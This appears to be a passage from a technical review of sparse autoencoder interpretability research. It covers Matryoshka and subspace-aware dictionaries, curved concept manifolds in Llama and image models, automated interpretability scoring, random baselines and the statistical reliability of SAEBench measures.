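Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues choose several sizes m and require the first m latents to reconstruct the activation on their own at each size. Apart from the auxiliary loss for dead latents, the loss is

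L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The first latents have to work without the others, so they tend to learn general concepts. Later latents can add detail.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, with the atom (1, 0). If this latent fires on (1, 1), the smallest dictionary has an error of 1. If it does not fire because a later latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, the error is 2. Absorption therefore carries a penalty that an ordinary SAE does not impose.

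In an artificial test with features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE absorbed general features into specific ones, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly the correct directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and less overlap between atoms than ordinary SAEs, but explained slightly less variance. They were also better at detecting concepts and removing chosen ones. As the dictionary grew, their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved, while other designs got worse.

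The other drawback is hedging. The smallest dictionary is a narrow SAE, so its best single atom in the example is (0.96, 0.29) rather than (1, 0). *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving each dictionary size its own weight in the loss. Putting less weight on the small dictionaries reduces hedging but increases absorption. The two errors partly cancel, because hedging adds the specific feature to the general latent's detector and absorption subtracts it. In a test with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the smallest dictionary gave almost correct latents.

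On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five dictionary sizes from 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This did better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on splitting, detecting concepts and one test of removing them. Higher weights on the small dictionaries did better on a second removal test, which should measure the same ability, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the two errors for every concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

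## What if a concept is a plane or a curve rather than a direction?

The dictionaries described so far give each latent one direction, and its coefficient measures how far an activation extends that way. This suits a property that is either present or absent, such as "starts with S", but it suits the day of the week less well. The days are not larger or smaller amounts of one property, and Monday follows Sunday, so a natural arrangement for them is a circle, which takes up two dimensions.

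### Circles, helices and surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For most concepts they wrote a template, such as "The date is" followed by a year, filled in many values and applied PCA to the activations at the last token. Days of the week formed a circle, years formed a helix, and temperatures and ages lay along lines. About 900 colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Nearby points on these shapes had similar meanings.

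To see whether these positions affect the output, the researchers divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the activations in each. They then moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly, for example between Wednesday and Thursday. This is good evidence that the model uses the position within these subspaces, but weaker evidence that the curve itself matters, because the researchers tested only paths along the curve.

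### Covering a circle with atoms

Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and only one atom may fire at a time. With n evenly spaced atoms, the worst point is halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/n from each. The best coefficient there is cos(π/n), which leaves an error of length

sin(π/n)

This is about 0.43 for 7 atoms and 0.16 for 20. Halving the error takes roughly twice as many atoms.

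On a sphere, each atom covers a cap, the set of points it can reconstruct within the permitted error ε. The surface of a sphere in D dimensions has D − 1 dimensions, so one cap covers a fraction of it roughly proportional to ε^(D−1). The number of atoms must therefore grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(D−1). For an error of 0.1, a circle needs 32 atoms, a sphere in three dimensions at least 400, and a sphere in four dimensions at least 4,700.

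These numbers fall sharply if several atoms can fire together. Three atoms 120 degrees apart reconstruct the whole circle exactly, with at most two active at any point. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general lower bound. If k atoms may fire at once, with coefficients of either sign, covering a sphere of radius t takes a number of atoms proportional to at least

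(t/ε)^((D−k)/k)

The exponent reaches zero at k = D, where D atoms are enough.

Most SAEs allow dozens of active latents, so they could represent a circle with a few atoms. The paper argues that the L1 penalty pushes them away from this solution. As with the east, north and north-east atoms earlier, an atom that points straight at an activation gives it a smaller L1 norm than several perpendicular atoms would. For an activation of length 1 in D dimensions, the largest such reduction is from √D to 1. Adding atoms in new directions remains worthwhile until they are about λ/t apart, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(D−1) atoms.

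The exponential count is best read as a worst case, because this proof covers only a single feature with constant strength and an L1 penalty. A real dictionary must divide its atoms among many features, and most newer SAEs have no L1 penalty. When the feature's strength varied in Michaud and colleagues' tests on spheres, adding latents soon stopped helping.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different shape:

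x = Σ_(i in active shapes) m_i

This resembles the Minkowski hypothesis, except that the shapes can be curved. If a shape M spans k dimensions, an SAE captures it when one fixed group S of at most k atoms reconstructs every point m on it to within ε:

‖m − Σ_(i in S) z_i(m) d_i‖ ≤ ε

A circle spans two dimensions, although one number is enough to give a position on it, so its group may have two atoms. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse encoder captures a shape if the dictionary contains suitable atoms and meets the coherence condition. They distinguish this from two other outcomes:

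| Outcome | Atoms used for the shape | Atoms that fire at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as it has dimensions | The whole group |
| Shattering | Many, each for its own small region | One or very few |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping regions | Several, changing gradually along the shape |

The definition of capture is too strict for an ordinary SAE in one respect. Because the SAE's coefficients are non-negative, two atoms can reconstruct only points in the wedge between them, not a full circle around the origin. Three atoms can reconstruct the circle exactly, and that solution is still compact, but it uses one more atom than the definition allows.

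To see which outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 shapes in 128 dimensions. The shapes were six variants each of eight types, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. Every activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25, then measured how well small groups of atoms reconstructed each shape's contribution.

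Capture was best near k = 4. With fewer active atoms, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with many more, the SAE spread each shape over redundant atoms. The peak is puzzling because k = 4 leaves an average of only one active atom per shape present, and one atom cannot specify a position on a sphere. The benchmark is also easier than it looks, because the subspaces of the 48 shapes have 126 dimensions in total and so fit into 128 dimensions without the superposition that Bhalla and colleagues expect in real networks.

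For language models, the researchers trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The SAEs needed many more atoms to reconstruct a concept's shape than the shape has dimensions, which the researchers classify as dilution. On the helix representing years, some latents fired every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, gives an example for temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fired at one end of the range, and one about extreme heat fired at the other.

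Dilution isn't always a problem for the user. A latent for cold weather is useful to someone who wants to detect cold weather. But nothing in the dictionary shows that this latent and the one for heat belong to the same scale.

### Grouping atoms by when they fire

One way to restore the connection is to look for groups among the latents of a trained SAE. The similarity of the atoms is a poor guide, since atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used firing patterns. They set s_i to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

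p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_(i<j) J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

Here h_i accounts for how often latent i fires. Given the activity of all the other latents, the coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. If two latents fire together only because each tends to fire with a third, their coupling is close to zero.

Couplings within a group should be positive under capture, negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. The method therefore clusters latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, and checks that each group's coefficients occupy only a few dimensions. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes.

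On Llama, the method found groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias and, unexpectedly, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The evidence that couplings beat other measures is weak, because it comes from only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. A simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, separated these three groups about as clearly. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because many latents respond to several things and blur the groups.

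### Does this explain unstable atoms and weak steering?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain several known weaknesses of SAEs, including why dictionaries differ between training runs. A ring of atoms can have any rotation around a circle, so each run might learn a different ring.

Their own evidence comes from comparing SAEs of different designs, not runs that differ only in their random seed. Atoms from different SAEs matched poorly, but the coefficients for points on a given shape were closely related. Some such agreement is inevitable, because two SAEs that both reconstruct a shape well must preserve its geometry.

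A rotated ring would also pass the usual stability test. If two rings of n atoms are half a step apart, the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest counterpart is cos(π/n), or 0.90 for 7 atoms and 0.99 for 20. Gerasimov and colleagues count 0.7 as a match, so they would classify these atoms as stable. But three atoms rotated by 60 degrees have a similarity of only 0.5 with their nearest counterparts. If geometry causes instability, it is more likely to do so where a few atoms share a subspace than where many atoms tile a curve.

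Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable atoms do share a subspace across runs, but its effective rank was about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for stable atoms. A handful of circles would need far fewer dimensions. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, so the unstable ones don't look like features for days or colours either. Shared subspaces probably explain some of the instability, but neither study shows that the atoms for known curved concepts are the ones that change between runs.

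The other weakness is that adding a single atom to an activation often steers a model poorly. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this pushes the activation off the curve, and the geometry supports them. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adding Thursday's atom to a Wednesday activation gives a point halfway between the two directions, with a length of 1.8. Removing Wednesday's contribution at the same time keeps the activation on the circle, and an SAE allows this too. The argument is therefore against adding a single atom, not against SAEs in general. Bhalla and colleagues did not steer with single atoms, so their results don't show how much of the poor steering comes from leaving the curve.

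### Atoms that are subspaces

Instead of grouping atoms after training, one can build the groups into the dictionary. The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), from the paper that proved the covering bound, divides its latents into blocks of r. The encoder computes a short vector of coefficients for each block,

p_g = E_g x

and keeps the s blocks whose vectors are longest. The other blocks are set to zero. There is no ReLU, so coefficients can be negative and a block can reach every point in its subspace. All the coefficients in a block switch on or off together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which compares block methods with SAEs on models that control robots, explains why this matters: if the model could select the coefficients separately, the block would break up into ordinary one-dimensional latents.

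The loss is

L = ‖x − Σ_(g in active blocks) D_g p_g‖² + λ Σ_g ‖D_g E_g‖_*

The last term is the nuclear norm, which adds up the factors by which the matrix D_g E_g stretches space along its principal directions. It pushes the less useful dimensions to zero, roughly as the L1 norm does with coefficients. A block of six atoms can therefore shrink to two dimensions if two are enough to represent its concept.

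The rank penalty also discourages splitting a concept between blocks. Suppose two blocks each handle half of a circle. The points in either half still span the whole plane, so both blocks need two dimensions, and their total penalty is larger than it would be for one block. The paper proves that for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with large enough blocks and a small enough penalty, every best solution uses one block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. These solutions differ only in which block they use and how its axes are rotated.

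This theorem covers only the lowest possible loss for one noiseless feature, so it does not guarantee that training succeeds on real activations. It also does not cover the opposite error, in which one block combines several concepts.

On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, SASA used half as many training tokens as existing SAEs. It explained slightly less variance on GPT-2 (98.8 against 99.1 per cent) and more on Mistral (98.6 against 96.7). Absorption on the first-letter test fell from 37.2 to 6.6 per cent and from 24.0 to 18.3 per cent. Other groups had trained the existing SAEs, so a fairer comparison is one on GPT-2 that used the same data and token budget throughout:

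| Design | Explained variance | Absorption | Automated interpretation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.993 | 0.114 | 0.831 |
| BatchTopK | 0.993 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| SASA | 0.989 | 0.046 | 0.833 |

The clear gain is in absorption. SASA's latents were no easier to describe than those of the best ordinary SAEs.

The paper's main example is a block of six atoms that responds to days, months, years and seasons. Joshua Engels and others had earlier found 35 ordinary SAE atoms for days, months and years in GPT-2. Within the block, PCA separates the four categories and puts the seasons in their cyclic order. But it takes 14 dimensions to account for 90 per cent of these concepts' variance in the original activations, so six atoms cannot capture all of their structure. It is also debatable whether days and years are one concept, and the block may have merged several circles that an analyst would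 prefer to keep separate.

### Blocks in image models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed a similar method, block-sparse featurizers, for image networks. They tried three versions. The first keeps the k blocks with the longest coefficient vectors. The second also makes the atoms within each block perpendicular and uses them as detectors. The third penalises the lengths of the blocks' coefficient vectors.

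On artificial data made by summing known shapes, a single block reconstructed 93 to 97 per cent of a shape's variance, where the best possible score was 99 per cent. A TopK SAE reconstructed about 53 per cent. Mixtures of factor analyzers scored 38 per cent, which rose to 88 per cent when they were changed to add regions together instead of averaging them. The test favours blocks because the data match the block model's assumptions, and because an SAE's non-negative coefficients disadvantage it on shapes that surround the origin.

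Larger blocks always reduce reconstruction error, so error alone is not a fair way to compare blocks with single directions on real activations. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy, including those for which blocks are active, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. The largest saving from using blocks is in specifying which ones are active. Choosing 32 active atoms out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits, while choosing 8 active blocks of four atoms from the same dictionary takes about 89. On DINOv3, an image network, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest.

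They also measured how many dimensions each block used, and found an average stable rank of about 3 even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it gives little weight to weaker directions.

A block for curves in the older network InceptionV1 shows that stable rank can understate the number of dimensions a concept uses. Earlier work had found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, while this one block covers all the angles. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, its position in the block traces a loop. Fel and colleagues split the loop into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. Each wave needs two dimensions, so the three together need six. But if each wave's variance divides evenly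 between its two dimensions, the stable rank is only about 3.4. The "two- to four-dimensional" concepts may therefore have more dimensions than that figure suggests.

The wave that repeats twice per turn explains the old observation that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. But any closed loop other than a circle or an ellipse contains waves that repeat more than once per turn, so the presence of such waves alone does not make them separate features.

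The best check against known facts used rendered objects under a simulated sun. As the sun moved, the length of one block's coefficient vector followed the brightness of the scene, and another block tracked the shadows. Both relationships held across twelve objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot. The researchers chose these two blocks because they varied with the lighting, which made a match likely, so the consistency across objects is more informative than the match itself.

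Fel and colleagues also trained blocks on SDXL, which generates images from text. When they prompted it for a pretzel and set the pretzel block to different points that occur in real activations, the pretzels had different twists and knots, so position within the block affects the image. They don't compare this numerically with steering by SAE atoms. They also suspect that blocks would suit language and video less well, so SASA's results on language models are a more important test of the general idea.

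### What is left to interpret in a block

An SAE latent has one atom to label. In a block, the individual atoms have no fixed meaning, because one can rotate the axes and the coefficients together without changing the reconstruction:

zD = (zQᵀ)(QD)

Here the rows of D are the block's atoms and Q is any rotation. Rotating the first axis to point along (3, 4) changes the coefficients of that point to (5, 0), but the activation stays the same.

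The rotation doesn't change the subspace, the length of the coefficient vector (5 in both cases) or the arrangement of the points. Fel and colleagues interpret the length as how strongly the concept is present. To describe the arrangement, they apply PCA to the block's contributions and colour each image patch by its position along the first three components. In one of their examples, from *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, one end of a block responds to the foot of an arch and the other to its top.

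PCA axes may not be meaningful within a block, just as they may not be in a whole layer. If points cover a circle evenly, variance is the same in every direction in its plane, so the principal components are arbitrary. A reader can usually label regions instead, such as Tuesday or the top of an arch, and describe their order. A block thus replaces many scattered labels with one description of how the regions are arranged, but someone still has to produce that description. The SASA paper acknowledges that it often relied on manual inspection for this.

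### Looking for triangles of belief

Some groups of atoms might form a simplex, such as a triangle, instead of a curve. Hidden Markov models give one reason to expect this. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. Someone who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state. The probabilities for three states sum to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle. Earlier studies found that small transformers trained on these token sequences arrange their activations in a simplex like this.

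*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, using a published SAE with 16,384 latents. The method grouped latents whose atoms lie near a common subspace, then fitted a neural version of archetypal analysis to each group's part of the reconstruction. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 latents each, looked like a simplex with three or four corners. Three groups of randomly chosen latents also passed this stage.

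Levinson then tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the next token's probabilities better than the best single latent in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the random groups did. This result doesn't rule out tiling, in which each latent covers only its own region, although Levinson takes it to do so. A position that combines several regional latents would also predict better than any one of them. A stronger test would compare the position with all the group's latents together.

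Three random groups are also too few for a reliable comparison with the real ones. If five of the 16 groups had been picked at random to pass, all five would have been real 29 per cent of the time. Two of the random groups, with 47 and 51 latents, were also much larger than any real group, so they had more chances to contain a single latent that is hard to beat.

The most convincing group has six latents, and its corners seem to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. It passed the prediction test near the corners, and its score for steering towards them, 0.42, was the highest of any group, although a random group reached 0.36. But another language model could hardly identify text from the second-person corner, even without steering. The usable evidence is therefore limited to the line between the first-person and third-person corners, which a single direction can describe.

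## Are the atoms interpretable?

People can use a dictionary only if they can describe its latents correctly. Most interpretability tests evaluate a latent's detector by measuring whether a short description predicts when the latent fires. Fewer tests address the separate question of whether the atom affects the network as the description suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest firings are nearly all on apostrophes, but whose weaker firings include other punctuation. It does not fire on every apostrophe, because other latents respond to the ones in "I'll" and "don't". Removing its contribution from the residual stream lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token more than for any other token. The label "apostrophes" therefore fits the strong firings and the effect on the output, but it leaves out the weaker firings on other punctuation and wrongly implies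 that the latent fires on every apostrophe.

### Rating examples by hand

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any other measure of interpretability. They divided the range from zero to a latent's largest coefficient into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each, so that the strongest activations would not dominate. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then rated latents and MLP neurons without knowing which were which. The rating combined Jermyn's confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the activations and their effect on the next token.

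Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. A score above 8 was good, and 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater and a one-layer model.

Strong firings of a latent fitted its explanation better than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this may be because the latent's direction is slightly off. Suppose properties A and B have perpendicular directions, and a latent meant to detect A points 0.95 along A and 0.31 along B. It fires at 9.5 on an activation with 10 units of A, and at 3.1 on one with 10 units of B. The strongest firings would then all come from A, while many of the weak ones would come from B.

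Sampling from every interval still does not test recall, because the rater sees only places where the latent fires.

### Having a language model write and test the description

Hand rating is too slow for thousands of latents. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had automated it for neurons earlier in 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to SAEs:

1. Record the latent's coefficients on a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 web texts, and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
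2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest firings, show five of them to GPT-4 and ask for a description.
3. Give only the description to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the coefficient at every token of ten other fragments. Five of these come from the strongest group and five are random fragments in which the coefficient varies.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients.

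SAEs beat the older methods in the early layers on this test, which used 150 directions per method. Individual scores were often modest. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and one about actions scored −0.11. Dictionaries with fewer atoms than the layer has dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones, so the advantage over other methods does not depend on overcompleteness.

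Mixing strong and random fragments can inflate the score. Suppose a latent has coefficients of 6, 10, 6 and 10 on four tokens of a text full of numbers, and 0 on four tokens of ordinary prose. Given the description "numbers", the judge predicts 8 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second. The correlation is 0.94, although the description explains none of the variation within the first text. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, the scores were much lower, though SAE latents still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers. Random fragments are a fairer test in principle, but ten of them contain only 640 tokens, in which a rare latent may hardly fire.

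Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing half of the test examples from across the full range of firing strengths. Anthropic's model Claude made 540 predictions per latent and again did better on latents than on neurons. They also ran one of the few tests of a latent's effect on the output. Claude read a description and judged whether a given token was among those that the latent makes most likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

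Predicting every coefficient, which researchers call simulation, takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing, two tests that take less compute and only require yes-or-no answers.

| Test | Procedure | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | A person judges whether examples fit one explanation | Cases where the concept is present but the latent is off |
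| Simulation | A language model predicts the coefficient at each token | Variation within a text |
| Detection | A language model picks out the texts in which the latent fires | Which token matters, and how strongly the latent fires |
| Fuzzing | A language model judges whether the marked tokens are ones on which the latent fires | How strongly the latent fires, and related cases outside the sample |
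| Concept matching | A program compares firings with human labels | Concepts that nobody labelled |

Detection is especially weak at measuring recall, the share of texts matching a description on which the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires only on citations of court cases, but its description says "legal text". A typical test contains 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 random texts on which it does not. If one random text in 100 is legal, a judge who follows the description exactly will be right 99.5 per cent of the time on average. The test would need legal texts without citations to expose the error, and a random sample rarely contains them.

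### Networks with random weights

A high score could also reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their model and training a new SAE on it. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers found no sensible description for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

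Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary model and on three random versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced all the trained weights. The third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings, which are the tokens' initial vectors. They also included a control in which a token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

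The main measure was fuzzing on 100 latents per SAE. Its score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding.

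This is partly because the residual stream carries each token's fixed initial vector forward even when the weights are random. A latent in any layer can therefore activate on only one token, such as "file", and "the word 'file'" describes that latent perfectly. When the control removes the fixed vectors, the high scores disappear.

The dictionaries did differ in a way the average score does not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest firings were spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but in random networks it tended to be lower and did not grow.

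The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions but were trained on only 100 million tokens, far fewer than in most studies. Some runs with a billion tokens gave similar results. The experiment is good evidence that latents can get a high average score even when the network has not learned what they describe. It is not evidence that the latents of trained networks are meaningless, since a latent for the word "file" is interpretable. An earlier study of transformers that play chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

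### Random atoms and random detectors

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the recovery test with known features, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
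- With a frozen encoder, the detectors keep their random directions, and only the thresholds and the atoms learn.

The evaluation used automated interpretation and two tests from *SAEBench*. Sparse probing picks the latent whose average coefficient differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a language or a profession, then measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts. Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark. For example, it transfers latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

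The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

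Korznikov and colleagues state that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline matched trained SAEs on all three. The sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on causal editing. The other two scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.06 below trained SAEs on sparse probing. The body of the paper gives the soft-frozen decoder's interpretability score as 0.88, not 0.87.

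"Match" is also too strong for the results as a whole. Each test included 30 comparisons, covering two SAE designs and three layers of two language models. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of the sparse probing comparisons and 20 of the causal editing comparisons.

Some of the close results on causal editing carry little information. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other attribute the same. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, all the SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

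### What an atom can learn at a cosine of 0.8

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, so the argument depends on whether its atoms are still essentially random. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that ordinary SAEs reach most of their final accuracy early. After 5 per cent of training, one SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, while most of its atoms were still close to their starting directions. They also calculate that the chance of any atom being able to reach a given direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They infer that the baseline succeeds without learning meaningful directions.

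This calculation rules out an atom that points exactly along a feature, but an atom can still learn a lot. Write an atom of length one as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to r. The squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so training can choose up to 36 per cent of it. If u is a feature's direction, the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is roughly 30 times what chance would give.

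Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The first row below uses atoms frozen at the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
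| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting training determine a tenth of each atom's squared length produces most of the gain in both explained variance and causal editing. The learned part of the atoms therefore seems to account for much of their performance, which undermines the view that nearly random directions are good enough. Korznikov and colleagues call their account of the mechanism a hypothesis.

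The soft-frozen decoder is also a poor baseline for interpretability scores, because the scores depend on when latents fire and its encoder trains freely. The frozen encoder is the relevant comparison, and it scored much lower. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Still, 30 per cent is a lot for random detectors, and some of them had coherent themes. A few convincing examples from a dictionary are therefore weak evidence that training found the themes they show.

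### Is a gap of 0.03 larger than the noise?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures in *SAEBench*. In one check, Chanin tested whether each measure depends on a latent's detector or its atom by shuffling the atoms of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, pairing each detector with another latent's atom. A second altered SAE had entirely random weights and a threshold that kept L0 the same. In the table, both probing measures use five latents, and sae-probes is a newer version of sparse probing with more datasets.

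| SAE | Automated interpretation | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled atoms | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms ruins the dictionary as a description of the layer, but it doesn't change the scores for automated interpretation or either kind of probing, because these three measures depend only on the detectors. A trained SAE scores higher than a completely random one on all three, but the random one still scores high. On automated interpretation they differ by only about 0.1, so a gap of 0.03 is about 30% of the difference between random and trained.

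To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of these scores is s, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With s estimated from only five runs, the scores of two SAEs must differ by about 3.93s for 95 per cent confidence that the difference is real.

| Measure | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
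|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation, 1,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.001 | 0.004 |

By this standard, a gap of 0.03 on automated interpretation would be reliable if each score came from 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents and a single run. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation was between 0.005 and 0.012. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the smallest reliable difference would be about 0.04, so the gap between 0.90 and the scores of 0.87 and 0.88 is probably too small to be reliable.

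The gap on sparse probing is 0.029, also below the threshold for single scores. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three training runs, but scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAEs and 0.014 for the frozen decoder. The gap is less than twice its standard error, which is not significant with so few runs. On causal editing, the baseline leads by 0.008, which is larger than the scoring noise but much smaller than the standard deviations between training runs, which were 0.04 to 0.05.

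None of the three gaps is clearly different from zero, but this does not show that the SAEs are equally good. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 0.04, and its useful range is only about 0.1, so it could miss a substantial loss of interpretability.

### Which benchmarks hold up?

A measure can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies, and compared each SAE's benchmark scores with how closely its atoms matched the true features. Automated interpretation and causal editing need real text, so Chanin could not check them this way. Chanin also followed SAEs for Gemma-2-2B through training, assuming that scores on a good measure should not get worse as an SAE learns.

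Two measures failed both checks, and Chanin advises against using either. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier for profession on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and measures whether that classifier gets worse by more than the classifiers for other professions do.

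With 500 deleted latents, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the artificial data, the rank correlation between spurious correlation removal and the true quality of the atoms was 0.65 with 10 deleted latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this measure than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation with 10 deleted latents had about zero correlation with the true quality.

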